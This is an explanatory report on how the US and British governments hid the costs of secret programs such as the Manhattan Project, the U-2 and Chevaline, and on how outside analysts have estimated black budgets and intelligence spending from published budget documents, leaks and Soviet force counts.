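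The Manhattan Project's plants made people curious. According to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, the project had cost $1.89 billion by the end of 1945. Oak Ridge accounted for 63 percent of this, Hanford, the plutonium works in Washington State, for 21 percent, and Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, for only 4 percent. Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, calculates that nearly three-quarters of the money went into building facilities rather than operating them. The project employed about 120,000 people when Patterson wrote, and members of Congress were hearing about it from their constituents.

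Other wartime spending made the bomb much easier to hide. According to the same Brookings figures, the United States spent more than three times as much on tanks as on the bomb. Groves's reaction to an early estimate of $100 million was that Army construction spent more than that in a normal week, according to the part of his memoir reproduced in Isegoria's *It was much less than our total over-all spending*.

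The Congressional Research Service put the project's peak-year funding at 1 percent of federal spending and 0.4 percent of gross domestic product (GDP). It gave the peak year as 1946, but the peak was almost certainly 1944 or 1945. The two shares imply that the government was spending about 40 percent of GDP, and *Federal Receipts and Outlays*, a table of historical budget data, lists federal spending at 43.6 percent of GDP in 1944, 41.9 percent in 1945 and only 24.8 percent in 1946. Brookings gives the peak year as 1944. One percent of that year's federal spending is about $0.9 billion, which would have been between 6 and 7 percent of the budget in 1941, before the United States entered the war.

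The US government publicly announced the Manhattan Project in August 1945, after the atomic bombing of Hiroshima. It had hidden the project from Germany, Japan and the American public for about three years, but the Soviet Union knew about it from spies inside the project.

### The U-2

The CIA did not initially need a disguised request to Congress to fund the U-2. At a planning meeting in late 1954, the Air Force promised engines from its own production orders. When Richard Bissell, the CIA official in charge, asked who would pay Lockheed, the manufacturer, for the airframes, nobody answered and everyone looked at him, suggesting that they expected the CIA to pay.

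The CIA paid from its director's Contingency Reserve Fund, according to the agency's official history, *The Central Intelligence Agency and Overhead Reconnaissance* (Pedlow and Welzenbach, 1992). Congress had provided this money before anyone had decided what it was for, and the director could use it for covert activities with the approval of the President and the budget director. The reserve would at least have kept the first payments from adding to the bump in the CIA's budget that Colby described.

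One of those payments was a check for $1.25 million, which Bissell mailed to the home of Lockheed's chief engineer in February 1955. The National Security Archive's *The Secret History of the U-2* (2013) describes it as an advance on a $22.5 million contract for 20 aircraft. Lockheed delivered them for $18,977,597, profit included, according to the Archive. That price covered only the airframes. The Air Force paid for the engines from its own budgets, and cameras, pilots and bases cost extra.

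Many people saw the U-2, so the U.S. government said it was for weather research. The Soviet Union tracked the first flights over its territory by radar in 1956 and protested, but neither government explained the flights to the public. The cover story lasted until May 1960, when the Soviets shot down a U-2 and captured its pilot. The CIA released a nearly complete version of its history of the program only after a 2005 request under the Freedom of Information Act.

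### Two stealth aircraft

*Classified Funding in the FY 2010 Defense Budget Request*, from the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington research group, counts both stealth aircraft, the F-117A and the B-2, as black programs. The government hid the F-117A's existence as well as its cost. The B-2 bomber was publicly known, but its cost was secret.

The F-117A first flew in 1981 and entered service in 1983 at a remote base in Nevada, where pilots flew it only at night. The money was in the Air Force's research and procurement accounts, probably in the mix of coded and disguised budget lines that Maroni described. The cost of the whole program is usually given as about $6.6 billion, for 59 operational aircraft and a few prototypes.

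The secrecy around the F-117A stealth fighter eroded long before the Pentagon revealed the aircraft. Newspapers wrote about a stealth fighter for years, and in 1986 a toy company sold a model of one, with the wrong shape and name. That July an F-117A crashed in California, and the Air Force sealed off the site. In November 1988 the Pentagon published a single blurred photograph because it wanted to fly the aircraft by day and alongside other units, which it could not have done unseen.

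The Reagan administration announced in 1981 that it would build a radar-evading bomber, the B-2, but classified the design and the yearly cost. In 1986 the Air Force released an overall estimate of $36.6 billion, in 1981 prices, for 132 aircraft. It showed the bomber to the public in November 1988, shortly before flight tests that people outside the base could watch. By the time the program's budget was made public in 1989, it had spent about $22 billion. Congress and the first Bush administration then cut the order repeatedly, and the Air Force ended up with 21 aircraft for about $45 billion. The end of the Cold War was a major reason for the cuts, but opponents could also use the price to argue against the bomber for the first time.

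### Britain's first bomb

Clement Attlee, Britain's Prime Minister from 1945, kept atomic decisions in small committees of ministers rather than the full cabinet. One of them, GEN 75, authorized a plutonium-producing reactor in December 1945, according to a British Academy chronology. In October 1946 the Chancellor, Hugh Dalton, and the trade minister, Stafford Cripps, told the same committee that the country could not afford £30–40 million over five years for a uranium plant. Ernest Bevin, the Foreign Secretary, said "We've got to have the bloody Union Jack on top of it," and won the argument.

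In January 1947 another committee, GEN 163, formally decided to develop a weapon at the only meeting it ever held. Dalton and Cripps, the two ministers who had objected to the expense, were not members and so were absent.

The Ministry of Supply, which bought equipment for the armed forces, ran Britain's atomic bomb project and listed its costs in budget estimates that did not identify them as spending on a bomb. Britain's open atomic energy program also provided cover. It had its own reactors and laboratories, and the public could assume the plutonium works were part of it.

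Britain disclosed that it was developing atomic weapons more than four years before its first test in October 1952, but it hid the cost. In May 1948 the defence minister, answering an arranged question in the House of Commons, mentioned the work and declined to say more. When Winston Churchill returned to office in October 1951, he was surprised to learn that Attlee's government had spent nearly £100 million without Parliament's noticing. That figure is rounded and includes plants that also served research, so it indicates only the scale of the spending.

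### Chevaline

Chevaline was a British upgrade to the submarine-launched Polaris missile, designed to get its warheads past the defenses around Moscow. Edward Heath's Conservative government went ahead with it in the early 1970s, and the Labour governments that followed continued it. These governments put its cost under general headings in the ordinary defense estimates, so members of Parliament approved the money each year without seeing the project listed.

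In 1977 Denis Healey, then Chancellor, questioned whether to spend more on Chevaline, and the Foreign Secretary, David Owen, argued that Britain did not need to be able to destroy Moscow, according to Scottish CND's *Unacceptable Damage* (2012). Scottish CND campaigns against nuclear weapons, but the arguments it describes were among the people responsible for them. Parliament could not join the debate because it did not know what the program was or what it cost.

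Parliament did know that something was going on. In June 1979 the new Conservative defence secretary, Francis Pym, told the Commons that the government would continue the program to modernize Polaris, according to Hansard (1979), the official record of debates. He didn't disclose the program's name or cost until January 24, 1980, in a debate that he described as the first on nuclear issues in 15 years. According to Hansard (1980), he put the total at about £1,000 million and said he could now "properly make public more information". Development was nearly complete. The government was also about to ask for a successor to Polaris, which Pym thought might cost £4,000–5,000 million, and hiding the cost of the modernization while doing so would have been awkward.

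The disclosure gave only the total. Two weeks later, when a member asked what Chevaline had cost in each of the previous three years, Pym said he had nothing to add to an earlier reply, according to Hansard. Hansard also shows that in October he gave the £1,000 million figure alongside the Polaris force's running costs of £165 million a year. The money Parliament had unknowingly spent on Chevaline would have run the whole force for about six years.

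The original 1972 estimate had been about £175 million. Inflation explains much of the increase, but the real cost still nearly doubled. In 1982 the Public Accounts Committee, which audits government spending for the Commons, complained that nobody had told Parliament. An exchange in Hansard (1987) indicates that the Ministry of Defence had by then agreed to notify the committee of costly projects, or only its chairman when a project was too sensitive to share with the other members.

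### Sums and shares

The table shows what each government had spent or committed by the time the secret ended. The conversions to 2026 money are approximate and depend on the price index. For the Manhattan Project, the Congressional Research Service's conversion implies about $33 billion today, while Wellerstein's, based on the cost of production labor, implies more than $40 billion.

Yearly figures are available only for the Manhattan Project. For the other programs except the U-2, the share is the total cost divided by all government spending over the same years. This is a minimum for the peak year, when the share must have been at least as high as the average. The U-2 figure assumes that the CIA paid for all 20 airframes in a single year, so it is a maximum for the airframes alone.

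| Program | Where the money was | Cost, and in 2026 money | Peak share of government spending | How long the secret held | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Two Army accounts | $1.9 billion ($33–43 billion) | About 1% | About 3 years | Use of the bomb and official announcement |
| U-2 (airframes only) | CIA director's reserve fund | $19 million ($0.2 billion) | Under 0.03% | About 5 years | The Soviet Union shot one down |
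| F-117A | Air Force accounts | $6.6 billion (about $20 billion) | At least 0.06% | About 10 years | Official announcement, after a crash and press reports |
| B-2 | Air Force accounts | $22 billion (about $65 billion) | At least 0.3% | About 8 years, for the yearly cost only | Official release as flight tests approached |
| British bomb | Ministry of Supply estimates | £100 million (£3–5 billion) | At least 0.5% | 16 months for the weapon, about 5 years for the cost | Official statement, then a change of government |
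| Chevaline | General defence headings | £1,000 million (£5–6 billion) | At least 0.1% | At least 6 years | Official announcement |

The largest sum in today's money is for the B-2, whose existence was public. A government that admits to a program and hides only the price does not have to explain the factories, the hiring and the test flights. The Manhattan Project was by far the largest program whose existence was also secret, and a world war helped to hide it. Among the American peacetime programs in the table, the F-117A spent the most under full secrecy, about $20 billion over a decade. Britain hid a larger share of its budget in peacetime than the United States did with the F-117A, but only for 16 months, after which it admitted that it was building a weapon.

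### What gave the programs away

Nobody outside government seems to have uncovered any of these programs by reading a budget. Crashes exposed the U-2 and the F-117A. In the other cases, officials chose when to disclose the program, usually because its next stage would be visible anyway or because they wanted money for something new.

The budget still put the secret at risk. Engel and Truman were both suspicious about waste and spending, and Engel grew more suspicious when the Army would not let him see what the money had built. It was the combination of spending and physical evidence that raised suspicion, since the appropriation alone looked dull and a large fenced site in Tennessee could have been anything in wartime.

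The Soviet Union knew about the Manhattan Project and the U-2 well before American taxpayers did. A hidden budget line may keep a program out of domestic debate, but that is of limited value against a rival with spies or radar.

War made concealment easier. Spending had grown so much that a billion dollars no longer stood out, censors controlled the press, and legislators were willing to defer to Stimson and Marshall. When Rayburn caught a colleague who knew the secret talking to a reporter, he told the reporter that a good American would not write about it, and the reporter didn't.

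The small circle helped because Rayburn and the others could not only keep quiet but also tell a committee to leave an item alone, which no War Department official could have done. But the excluded members kept asking questions. A year after the House leaders agreed to the plan, Patterson was offering a critic partial accounts to hold off an investigation. The war ended six months later, so nobody knows how long that would have worked.

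Pry suggests that partisanship would make such an arrangement impossible in today's Congress. Edmondson, who covers Congress, is less sure. In her experience, senior members of the national security committees are less partisan and more discreet than their colleagues, and few others would learn such a secret. Her argument is stronger on leaks by these senior members, while Pry's applies more to the hundreds of members who would have to accept "don't ask" as an answer.

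### The programs missing from the table

The table is biased because it cannot include programs that are still secret. The known cases may be the ones that governments hid worst. Suppose a government starts ten secret programs in the same year, and four come to light after five years while the other six stay hidden for fifty. A historian writing after twenty years would find only the four and conclude that such secrets last about five years.

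Two things limit the problem. Several of these secrets ended because a government no longer needed them, so they are not all examples of failed concealment. And the bias is probably weaker for very large, old programs. A second Manhattan Project from the 1940s would have left behind factories, contaminated land and tens of thousands of former employees, and it is hard to believe no historian would have found it by now. But a program the size of the U-2 from the same period might well have escaped notice, and so might a much larger one that began ten years ago.

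The known cases are also biased toward success. Governments like to announce a bomb that works or an aircraft that radar can't detect. They have less reason to declassify a program that failed, and its budget may stay secret long after the money is spent.

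## How do analysts estimate secret totals, and how accurate have they been?

Outsiders can get a good idea of how much the United States spends in secret from budget documents, although nobody exposed the Manhattan Project or the stealth fighter by reading a budget. The Pentagon publishes thousands of budget lines with prices, and a total for each account. The totals include secret items with no published price, so the listed prices add up to less than the total. Journalists, research groups and Congress's researchers have measured this gap since at least the 1980s. An official total published in 1997 and a leak in 2013 make it possible to check some of their estimates.

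### Adding up the marked lines

The easiest method is to add up every line that the budget openly marks as classified, but these lines reveal little. The Department of Defense's *Classified Programs Summary* for fiscal 2005 requests $544 million for equipment for four agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), down from $844 million in 2003, and refers readers to secret budget books for the reasons. An outsider could see that this spending had fallen by more than a third in two years, but not which of the four agencies was buying less.

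The Congressional Research Service used this method to count $89.9 billion, or 10.6 percent of the Pentagon's request for fiscal 2025, including operating costs as well as procurement and research. Anyone can check the arithmetic by adding up the same lines, but the count leaves out secret money listed under an ordinary name.

The count is also not an estimate of intelligence spending, although the government's intelligence request for the same year was similar, at $101.6 billion. The intelligence budget can include programs whose costs are public. In 2003, for example, it included the Army's GUARDRAIL, an airborne system for intercepting signals, even though the Army published the system's cost, according to *Declaration of Steven Aftergood*. Aftergood, who ran the Federation of American Scientists' work on government secrecy, made this sworn statement in a lawsuit over budget secrecy.

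### Subtracting the visible lines

The Pentagon sometimes publishes a secret budget line without its price. Analysts can work out the combined price of such lines by subtraction. Suppose an Air Force missile account totals $5.0 billion and the lines with prices add up to $4.2 billion. The lines without prices must then total $800 million. If one of them is an imaginary $600 million satellite called Copper Finch, the $800 million includes its cost plus $200 million for something else. But if Copper Finch is listed under a false name with a price, analysts using this method will count it as visible spending and miss it.

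Todd Harrison's 2009 study for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, or CSBA, used both adding and subtracting to build a series from fiscal 1987 to 2010. It covers acquisition, which means developing and buying equipment. For 2008 to 2010, Harrison took the sums directly from the lines marked as classified. Earlier budget books did not always give those sums, so for the years before 2008 he worked in three steps:

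1. He added up the priced lines in each procurement account and research category, and subtracted the result from the published total.
2. He searched the same accounts for priced lines with code names, such as Link Plumeria and Black Light, or with titles that describe nothing, such as "Special Update Program", and added up their prices.
3. He combined the two results for each military department.

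For the 2010 request, Harrison's total was $35.8 billion, or 17 percent of all acquisition funding. It was split almost evenly between procurement and research. More than 80 percent was in the Air Force's budget, where classified programs made up 42 percent of procurement and 43 percent of research. According to Harrison, the Air Force's share was so large because its accounts were believed to contain money for the CIA, the NSA and the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), and because it was responsible for most military satellites.

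Harrison's 17 percent is the secret share of acquisition spending, while the Congressional Research Service's 10.6 percent is all secret spending as a share of the whole defense request, which includes soldiers' pay. The lower figure therefore does not show that secrecy declined.

The government publishes no total for secret acquisition, so outsiders can't check Harrison's figure directly. Harrison's switch in 2008 from subtraction to the marked lines provides an indirect check, because the series would probably have jumped if subtraction had been badly wrong. The Air Force figure hardly moved, from $26.9 billion in 2007 to $27.0 billion in 2008. The Navy's classified research, however, fell from $2.6 billion to $1.4 billion. Some of that fall may be real, but the method probably explains much of it, because the figures now include code-named lines only if the Pentagon marked them as classified.

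Other people have obtained similar results by subtraction. Sweetman's *In Search Of The Pentagon's Billion Dollar Hidden Budgets* found $12.4 billion of classified research and procurement in the Air Force's plans for fiscal 2001, and Harrison's table gives $12.2 billion for the same year. This shows only that the method is repeatable, since two people doing the same sum with similar documents should agree. Simple mistakes are also possible. In Harrison's table, classified research for 2001 adds up to $8.4 billion across the separate military departments and agencies, but the Pentagon-wide row gives $10.6 billion.

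The series can also show a very large program leaving the black budget. The Air Force's classified acquisition fell from $15.4 billion in fiscal 1988 to $11.4 billion in 1989, around the time the government made the B-2 bomber's budget public. The Air Force had also just acknowledged the F-117A, so the B-2 may account for only part of the $4 billion drop. An analyst in 1988 could not have told from the total that it included a bomber.

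### Different definitions, different totals

Estimates from the late 1980s differ much more widely than Harrison's and Sweetman's do. According to an index of investigative reporting kept by IRE, an American journalists' association, the Philadelphia Inquirer put the black budget at $35 billion in 1987, after a reporter spent several years going through Pentagon budget documents line by line. Harrison's figure for that year is $20.8 billion. Tim Weiner, an Inquirer reporter, then wrote a book on the subject. C-SPAN's *Blank Check*, a page about a television interview with him, gives $10.3 billion for 1990, compared with Harrison's $15.4 billion.

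Actual spending can't have changed that much in three years. The Inquirer's total included secret intelligence activities as well as military ones, while Harrison left out the cost of operations and staff. Weiner's later figure was for the Pentagon's secret budget and apparently covered a narrower group of programs. These differences in definition affect the totals more than any likely arithmetic error, so anyone comparing black budget estimates needs to know what each one counts.

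The same confusion affected the intelligence budget. In May 2002 the Washington Post reported that this budget had reached almost $35 billion. The American Prospect's *Top Secret Sometimes* (2002) said that anyone could get a fairly accurate figure by adding up the Pentagon's unclassified spending and subtracting it from the official total. But this method counts secret spending of all kinds, including bombers, and misses intelligence money in budget lines that look ordinary. Harrison's classified acquisition total for 2002 was only $18.2 billion. The Post's number may well have been right, but it probably came from people who had seen the budget rather than from subtraction.

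### Code names and the Aurora mystery

Analysts can use code names to follow a program from year to year. For fiscal 1993, the Navy requested $86.8 million for a research program called Chalk Eagle, while the Air Force listed Centennial and Senior Citizen without prices, according to a Jane's Defence Weekly analysis reported by Stars and Stripes (1992). The first word of a two-word name often identifies the service that owns the program. According to Sweetman, "Chalk" usually meant the Navy, "Tractor" the Army, and "Have", "Senior" or "Constant" the Air Force. These nicknames are unclassified and are used for budgets and contracts. A program may also have a secret one-word name known only to people with full access.

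Tracking a program's name from one budget to the next can reveal roughly how far the program has progressed. A few tens of millions of dollars a year suggests research, and a sudden rise into the billions suggests production. Analysts made their best-known mistake by reasoning this way.

In February 1985 the Pentagon's procurement book included a line called "Aurora", near the entries for known spy planes. Accounts differ on the sums, but the usual figures are about $80 million for fiscal 1986 and $2.3 billion for 1987. The line then disappeared from later budgets. Many readers took this to mean that a new reconnaissance aircraft was going into production and then into deeper secrecy. The theory seemed even more plausible when the Air Force retired its fastest spy plane, the aging SR-71, in 1990 without announcing a successor.

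Other evidence also appeared to support the existence of a secret high-speed aircraft. In 1991 and 1992, people in southern California heard unexplained sonic booms, and government seismologists' first results suggested that high-speed aircraft had caused them. A later Air Force study attributed one of the booms to Navy fighters offshore. Sweetman, who took the idea of a secret aircraft seriously, replied that the military used cover stories so often that nobody could tell whether the study was genuine.

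Ben Rich, who had run Lockheed's secret aircraft division, the Skunk Works, gave a more ordinary explanation in his 1994 memoir, *Skunk Works*. He wrote that a Pentagon officer had picked "Aurora" as the name for money connected with the competition to build the B-2. The name leaked during the budget process, and the press took it to be the name of a hypersonic aircraft.

Rich's word alone wouldn't settle the matter because, as Sweetman pointed out, people with access to an unacknowledged program have to deny that it exists, since a "no comment" would amount to confirmation. The dates are also a problem, because Northrop won the B-2 competition in 1981, more than three years before the line appeared, though the name may have stayed in use after the competition ended.

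The B-2 is still the better explanation for the Aurora budget line. The program had spent about $22 billion by 1989, so it could easily have absorbed $2.3 billion in one year, and no Aurora spy plane has come to light in four decades. The budget line was probably real, and the sum may have been too, but readers wrongly inferred what it bought from its name and the items listed near it.

### Comparing two versions of a budget

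An outsider can identify a vague line more reliably if its price changes for a known reason. In September 1995, after the discovery of the NRO's unspent billions, newspapers reported that Congress had cut "more than $1 billion" from the agency's budget. The final report on the 1996 defense bill came out the same week. Secrecy & Government Bulletin's *Congress Erodes Intelligence Budget Secrecy* (1995), which Aftergood wrote, compared it with the original request to see where the money had gone. Two Air Force lines stood out:

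| Line | Account | Approved for 1996 | Cut from the request | Taken back from 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected Activities | Other procurement | $4.9 billion | About $500 million | $180 million |
| Special Programs | Missile procurement | $1.2 billion | About $400 million | $120 million |

The cuts total $1.2 billion. From this match and some earlier sources, Aftergood concluded that "Special Programs" funded satellites for the Air Force's part of the NRO, and that "Selected Activities" contained the CIA's part of the NRO as well as the CIA's own budget. He placed the NRO's research money in a third line, the Air Force's $3.3 billion "Classified Programs".

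"More than $1 billion" is imprecise, and other combinations of cuts might also have matched it. But strong support came 30 years later, in 2025, when the NRO released the 1977 investigation by Schmidt and Anderson. It confirmed that the agency had kept its money in exactly the three accounts Aftergood had identified by comparing public documents.

The three lines, which totaled $9.4 billion, also give a rough idea of the NRO's size. A congressional slip had recently suggested that the CIA cost about $3.1 billion, which would leave about $6.3 billion for the NRO and anything else in those lines. The NRO's true figure could have been lower if the lines also covered other spending, or higher if, as Aftergood thought, the Navy's budget contained more NRO money.

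### Slips and unlabeled charts

In July 1994, Congress voted against publishing even the total intelligence budget. A few months later, the House Appropriations Committee mistakenly left the secret figures in a published volume of hearings on the 1995 defense budget. Secrecy & Government Bulletin's *Congress Mistakenly Publishes Intelligence Budget* (1994) collected the figures, which were scattered over several pages. The Pentagon's part of the national intelligence request was $16.3 billion, including $3.1 billion for the CIA. Tactical intelligence for the armed forces was another $10.4 billion. Together they came to $26.7 billion, not counting a few hundred million dollars for intelligence work in civilian departments.

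Congress had also published similar but less complete figures for the previous year. The Bulletin blamed clerical error and thought more mistakes were inevitable because the secrecy rules were so complicated. A censor who removes a number from one page has to remember every other page where it appears or where a reader could work it out.

In March 1996, the Commission on the Roles and Capabilities of the United States Intelligence Community published a graph of the main agencies' funding and staff in *The Cost of Intelligence*. The commission stated that the NRO had the highest funding of any program, but it gave no dollar amounts because they were classified.

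John Pike of the Federation of American Scientists noticed that the graph included the Defense Mapping Agency, whose budget was public. The agency had received about $826 million in 1995 and employed some 7,400 people. The federation's *Intelligence Agency Budgets* explains that this one known point gave Pike a scale for the whole graph. If the mapping agency's mark had been one centimeter above the bottom line, for example, an agency with a mark four centimeters up would have had a budget of about $3.3 billion.

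The Washington Post used much the same method and put the NSA, including its military branches, at around $3.7 billion and nearly 40,000 people, according to an excerpt John Young posted to a mailing list (Young (1996), in *DOT_con*). The method works only if the commission drew its graph to scale. Pike also had to use the mapping agency's 1995 budget to read a graph for 1996. Neither problem is likely to have caused a large error, and Pike found the results generally consistent with the federation's earlier estimates.

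In 2003, when Aftergood was suing for the 2002 intelligence budget total, the director of the CIA attached to his sworn statement an analysis that Pike had written in 1996, apparently this one. Aftergood called it speculative and argued that nobody could break down a total that covered thousands of programs. A brief in the case, posted by the Federation of American Scientists, cites a sworn statement in which Pike himself said that a budget total can't be reverse engineered into its parts.

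Both sides had a reason to argue as they did, but Pike's two positions are compatible. A total alone doesn't reveal its parts, but the commission had published much more than a total. It had shown how the agencies' budgets compared, and one of those budgets was public.

### A worked example: the Air Force's 2027 request

The Department of the Air Force, which includes the Space Force, now publishes two relevant totals. One is the sum of its classified lines. The other is its pass-through funding, which is in its budget but belongs to other agencies. It seems easy to find the department's own secret spending by subtracting the second from the first. The tables in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pass-Through and Classified Spending* make it possible to try, in billions of dollars:

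| Fiscal year | Air Force classified lines | Space Force classified lines | All classified lines | Pass-through | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45.0 | 5.4 | 50.4 | 45.2 | 5.2 |
| 2026 | 48.0 | 6.6 | 54.6 | 48.3 | 6.3 |
| 2027 (requested) | 57.0 | 17.3 | 74.3 | 52.3 | 22.0 |

The result for 2027 is $22.0 billion, but the earlier years show that this is only a rough guess. In 2025 the difference was $5.2 billion, less than the Space Force's classified lines alone. The Congressional Research Service found that $44.9 billion of the pass-through requested for that year was in the Air Force's part of the budget and only $0.3 billion in the Space Force's. Subtracting $44.9 billion from the Air Force's $45.0 billion leaves about $100 million for all its own secret programs, yet the F-117A alone cost several times that in an average year of the 1980s.

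The subtraction works only if all the pass-through money is in lines marked as classified, and some of it may not be. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in 2016, citing a RAND study, that the pass-through mainly paid for national intelligence, special operations and the military health program. If $10 billion of the 2027 pass-through is in ordinary lines, only $42.3 billion of it is in the classified ones, and the department's own share of those lines rises to $32.0 billion. In general:

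own secret programs = $22.0 billion + pass-through outside the classified lines + own secret money in unmarked lines

Outsiders do not know the last two amounts, but neither can be negative. So $22.0 billion is a minimum, provided that the two published totals cover the same budget. The maximum for the marked lines is the full $74.3 billion, and the published figures give no clear maximum for the unmarked ones.

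The yearly change is more informative than the level. The classified lines are $19.8 billion higher than in 2026, with $9.0 billion of the increase in the Air Force and $10.8 billion in the Space Force. (The magazine's text gives nearly $9 billion for the two together, but its tables show that this is the Air Force's increase alone.) Pass-through rises by only $4.0 billion. Even if all of that is in classified lines, almost $16 billion of the increase must have another cause. The department may be planning much more secret work, particularly in space, or officials may have moved existing programs into classified lines. Congress may also approve less than the department requested.

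The pass-through also distorts comparisons between the armed forces. In the fiscal 2017 request it was $34.2 billion, a fifth of the Air Force's budget. The Air Force appeared to get 28.8 percent of the Pentagon's base budget, but its share without the pass-through was 23 percent, slightly less than the Army's. Harrison called the arrangement a "historical artifact" of programs that began with the Air Force at the start of the space age.

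### The test of 1997

The first official total came in October 1997. The CIA's *DCI Statement on FY97 Intelligence Budget* (1997) gave $26.6 billion for intelligence and related activities, and added that the government would release nothing about single agencies or programs. The main earlier figures were already close:

| Source | Figure | Difference from $26.6 billion |
|---|---|---|
| House committee's slip, 1995 request | $26.7 billion | 0.4 percent too high |
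| Council on Foreign Relations estimate | About $28 billion | 5 percent too high |

The estimate by the Council on Foreign Relations, a research organization, comes from Editor & Publisher's *Declassifying the CIA Budget*, which called the total one of Washington's worst-kept secrets. The figures are for different years, but this adds only a small error because intelligence spending changed little in the mid-1990s. The CIA had not explained what the official total included. The Congressional Research Service inferred from its close match with the slip that it covered both national and military intelligence.

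This was a good result but a weak test of budget reading, because the Council's experts may have repeated what was already in the press or what officials had told them. The New York Times had already reported the 1994 slip under a headline about a "$28 billion" spying budget, and the Council put the CIA at about $3 billion, close to the figure in the slip.

Experts have disagreed about whether outsiders could estimate the intelligence total. In 2002 Aftergood called it "definitely still secret" but "also relatively obvious". In 2007 Best and Bazan wrote that careful study of the official data would not give a valid sense of the intelligence budget's size or content. Both views could be right, because Aftergood could also draw on accidental disclosures, leaks and news reports.

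Once the government had released one total, analysts could calculate others from published percentages. While every total was still secret, the 1996 commission had reported that intelligence spending, after inflation, grew by 125 percent from 1980 to 1989 and then fell to 80 percent above its 1980 level. The Congressional Research Service converted the official 1997 figure into 2014 prices, about $37 billion. Dividing that by 1.8 gives just under $21 billion for 1980, and multiplying the 1980 figure by 2.25 gives about $47 billion for 1989. The Service asked the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to confirm its estimates but got no confirmation.

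### The test of 2013

On August 29, 2013, the Washington Post published parts of the $52.6 billion fiscal 2013 budget request for national intelligence, which former NSA contractor Edward Snowden had leaked. The request included $14.7 billion for the CIA, $10.8 billion for the NSA and $10.3 billion for the NRO, according to TheBlaze's *Revealed the Black Budget for 16 U.S. Spy Agencies* (2013). A Congressional Research Service report on intelligence spending, published three weeks later, had to leave out these details because the document was still classified.

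The NSA offers the best comparison. The Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Agency Budgets Revealed in Washington Post* (2013) noted that CNN Money had reported an estimate of about $10 billion in June 2013. That estimate was 7 percent too low. An outside estimate of the NRO's budget from the same months is hard to find. The leaked documents put that budget at $10.4 billion in 2012, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Redacted Budget Book Provides a Peek at the NRO*, so it had been fairly steady.

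The leak also makes it possible to test a common shortcut, which is to assume that each agency's share of the total stays the same. Suppose an analyst in early 2013 had taken the figures for the mid-1990s, divided them by the $16.3 billion national total from the slip, and applied those shares to the 2013 request:

| Agency | Mid-1990s estimate | Share of national total | Projected for 2013 | Leaked request | Error |
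|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIA | $3.1 billion | 19 percent | $10.0 billion | $14.7 billion | 32 percent too low |
| NSA | $3.7 billion | 23 percent | $11.9 billion | $10.8 billion | 11 percent too high |
| NRO | $6.3 billion | 39 percent | $20.3 billion | $10.3 billion | 97 percent too high |

The NRO's $6.3 billion is the least certain figure in the table because it is only what was left in three budget lines after subtracting the CIA's share. But the commission's statement that the NRO had the most money in 1996 supports the general picture. By 2013 the CIA had overtaken it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Newer News* (2013) quotes the New York Times describing the CIA's role in the leaked budget as "surprisingly dominant". People who followed these agencies closely had known the official total for years without realizing how much its division among the agencies had changed.

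### How far off the estimates are

The tests are few, and most are from years when outsiders had recent inside information. They still suggest very different errors for different quantities:

| Quantity | Likely error |
|---|---|
| Money in lines marked as classified | Almost none, apart from mistakes in addition |
| Total intelligence spending, with a recent slip or leak | About 5 percent |
| One agency, with recent inside information | About 10 percent, based on one good case |
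| One agency, from shares 15 or more years old | 10 to 100 percent |
| The Air Force department's own secret programs | Only a minimum is known |
| The purpose of a single secret line | Unreliable without outside evidence |

The main gap in these estimates is secret spending that the Pentagon lists under ordinary names. An analyst could add up every classified line correctly and still miss a large disguised program. None of the tests shows how much money the Pentagon hides this way, because the 1997 total and the 2013 leak covered only intelligence, and secret weapons programs have had no comparable disclosure.

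Outsiders are most likely to spot a single program when it changes a total by several billion dollars in a year. Even then, they need other evidence to learn what the money is for. Such evidence matters even more in states that publish little of their budgets, where estimates often start from physical counts.

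## How do outsiders estimate secret spending in states that publish little?

Outsiders can add and subtract thousands of lines in the American budget. The Soviet Union published only one defense figure a year, and it was far too low. Russia still publishes totals for the main parts of its budget but hides much of the detail, and China's published defense budget omits a good deal of military spending. Analysts have had to use different methods for each state.

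### The Soviet Union: good counts, bad prices

For most of the 1970s the official Soviet defense budget stayed at 17 or 18 billion rubles a year, while the armed forces visibly grew. Some Western analysts started from this figure and looked for military costs under other headings. The CIA ignored the figure and estimated the cost of Soviet forces by counting the units in each military program, pricing each unit and adding up the results. This was called the building-block method, or direct costing. According to *Russian Military Budget Expenditures*, a page by the defense website GlobalSecurity.org, only the CIA used it, because it required so much data on Soviet forces.

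An invented country with a small army shows how it works:

| Item | Number | Price in rubles | Cost in rubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tanks | 2,000 | 200,000 | 400 million |
| New fighter aircraft | 100 | 3 million | 300 million |
| Soldiers | 1 million | 1,000 a year | 1,000 million |
| Total | | | 1,700 million |

Suppose a country's economy produces 20 billion rubles a year, and analysts estimate that the military takes 8.5 percent of it, or 1.7 billion. If they then learn that tanks and aircraft cost twice as much as they had assumed, their estimate rises to 2.4 billion rubles, or 12 percent of the economy, even though the military has the same equipment as before.

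The CIA was much better at counting weapons than at estimating what they cost. Satellite photographs showed airfields and submarine yards, but not the inside of factories or the prices they charged.

The CIA also estimated in dollars what the Soviet forces would have cost the United States. It explained that these figures conveyed the size of the Soviet effort and did not measure what Moscow actually spent, which it tried to estimate by recreating Soviet prices in rubles. The dollar figures were easy to misread because they depended on American prices. At an American wage of, say, $15,000, the million soldiers in the example cost $15 billion, and a raise for American troops would increase that estimate even if the foreign army stayed the same. By this measure, the CIA put Soviet military programs at $235 billion in 1983, compared with American spending of $204 billion.

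Until the mid-1970s, the CIA thought that defense took 6 to 8 percent of the Soviet Union's gross national product. In 1976 it raised the estimate to between 11 and 13 percent and roughly doubled its ruble total. Nearly all of the change came from prices, because new intelligence, reportedly including a Soviet figure of about 50 billion rubles for 1970, had convinced the agency that Soviet arms factories were much less efficient than it had assumed. The new estimate meant that the same army was a heavier burden on the Soviet economy, but some American politicians took it as evidence of a military buildup.

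A year later, the CIA's *Estimated Soviet Defense Spending in Rubles* (1977) put Soviet defense spending at 40–45 billion rubles for 1970 and 52–57 billion for 1976. These ranges are narrow for an agency that had just doubled its estimate. They probably reflect the uncertainties the analysts knew about, and the analysts had not known that their earlier prices were wrong.

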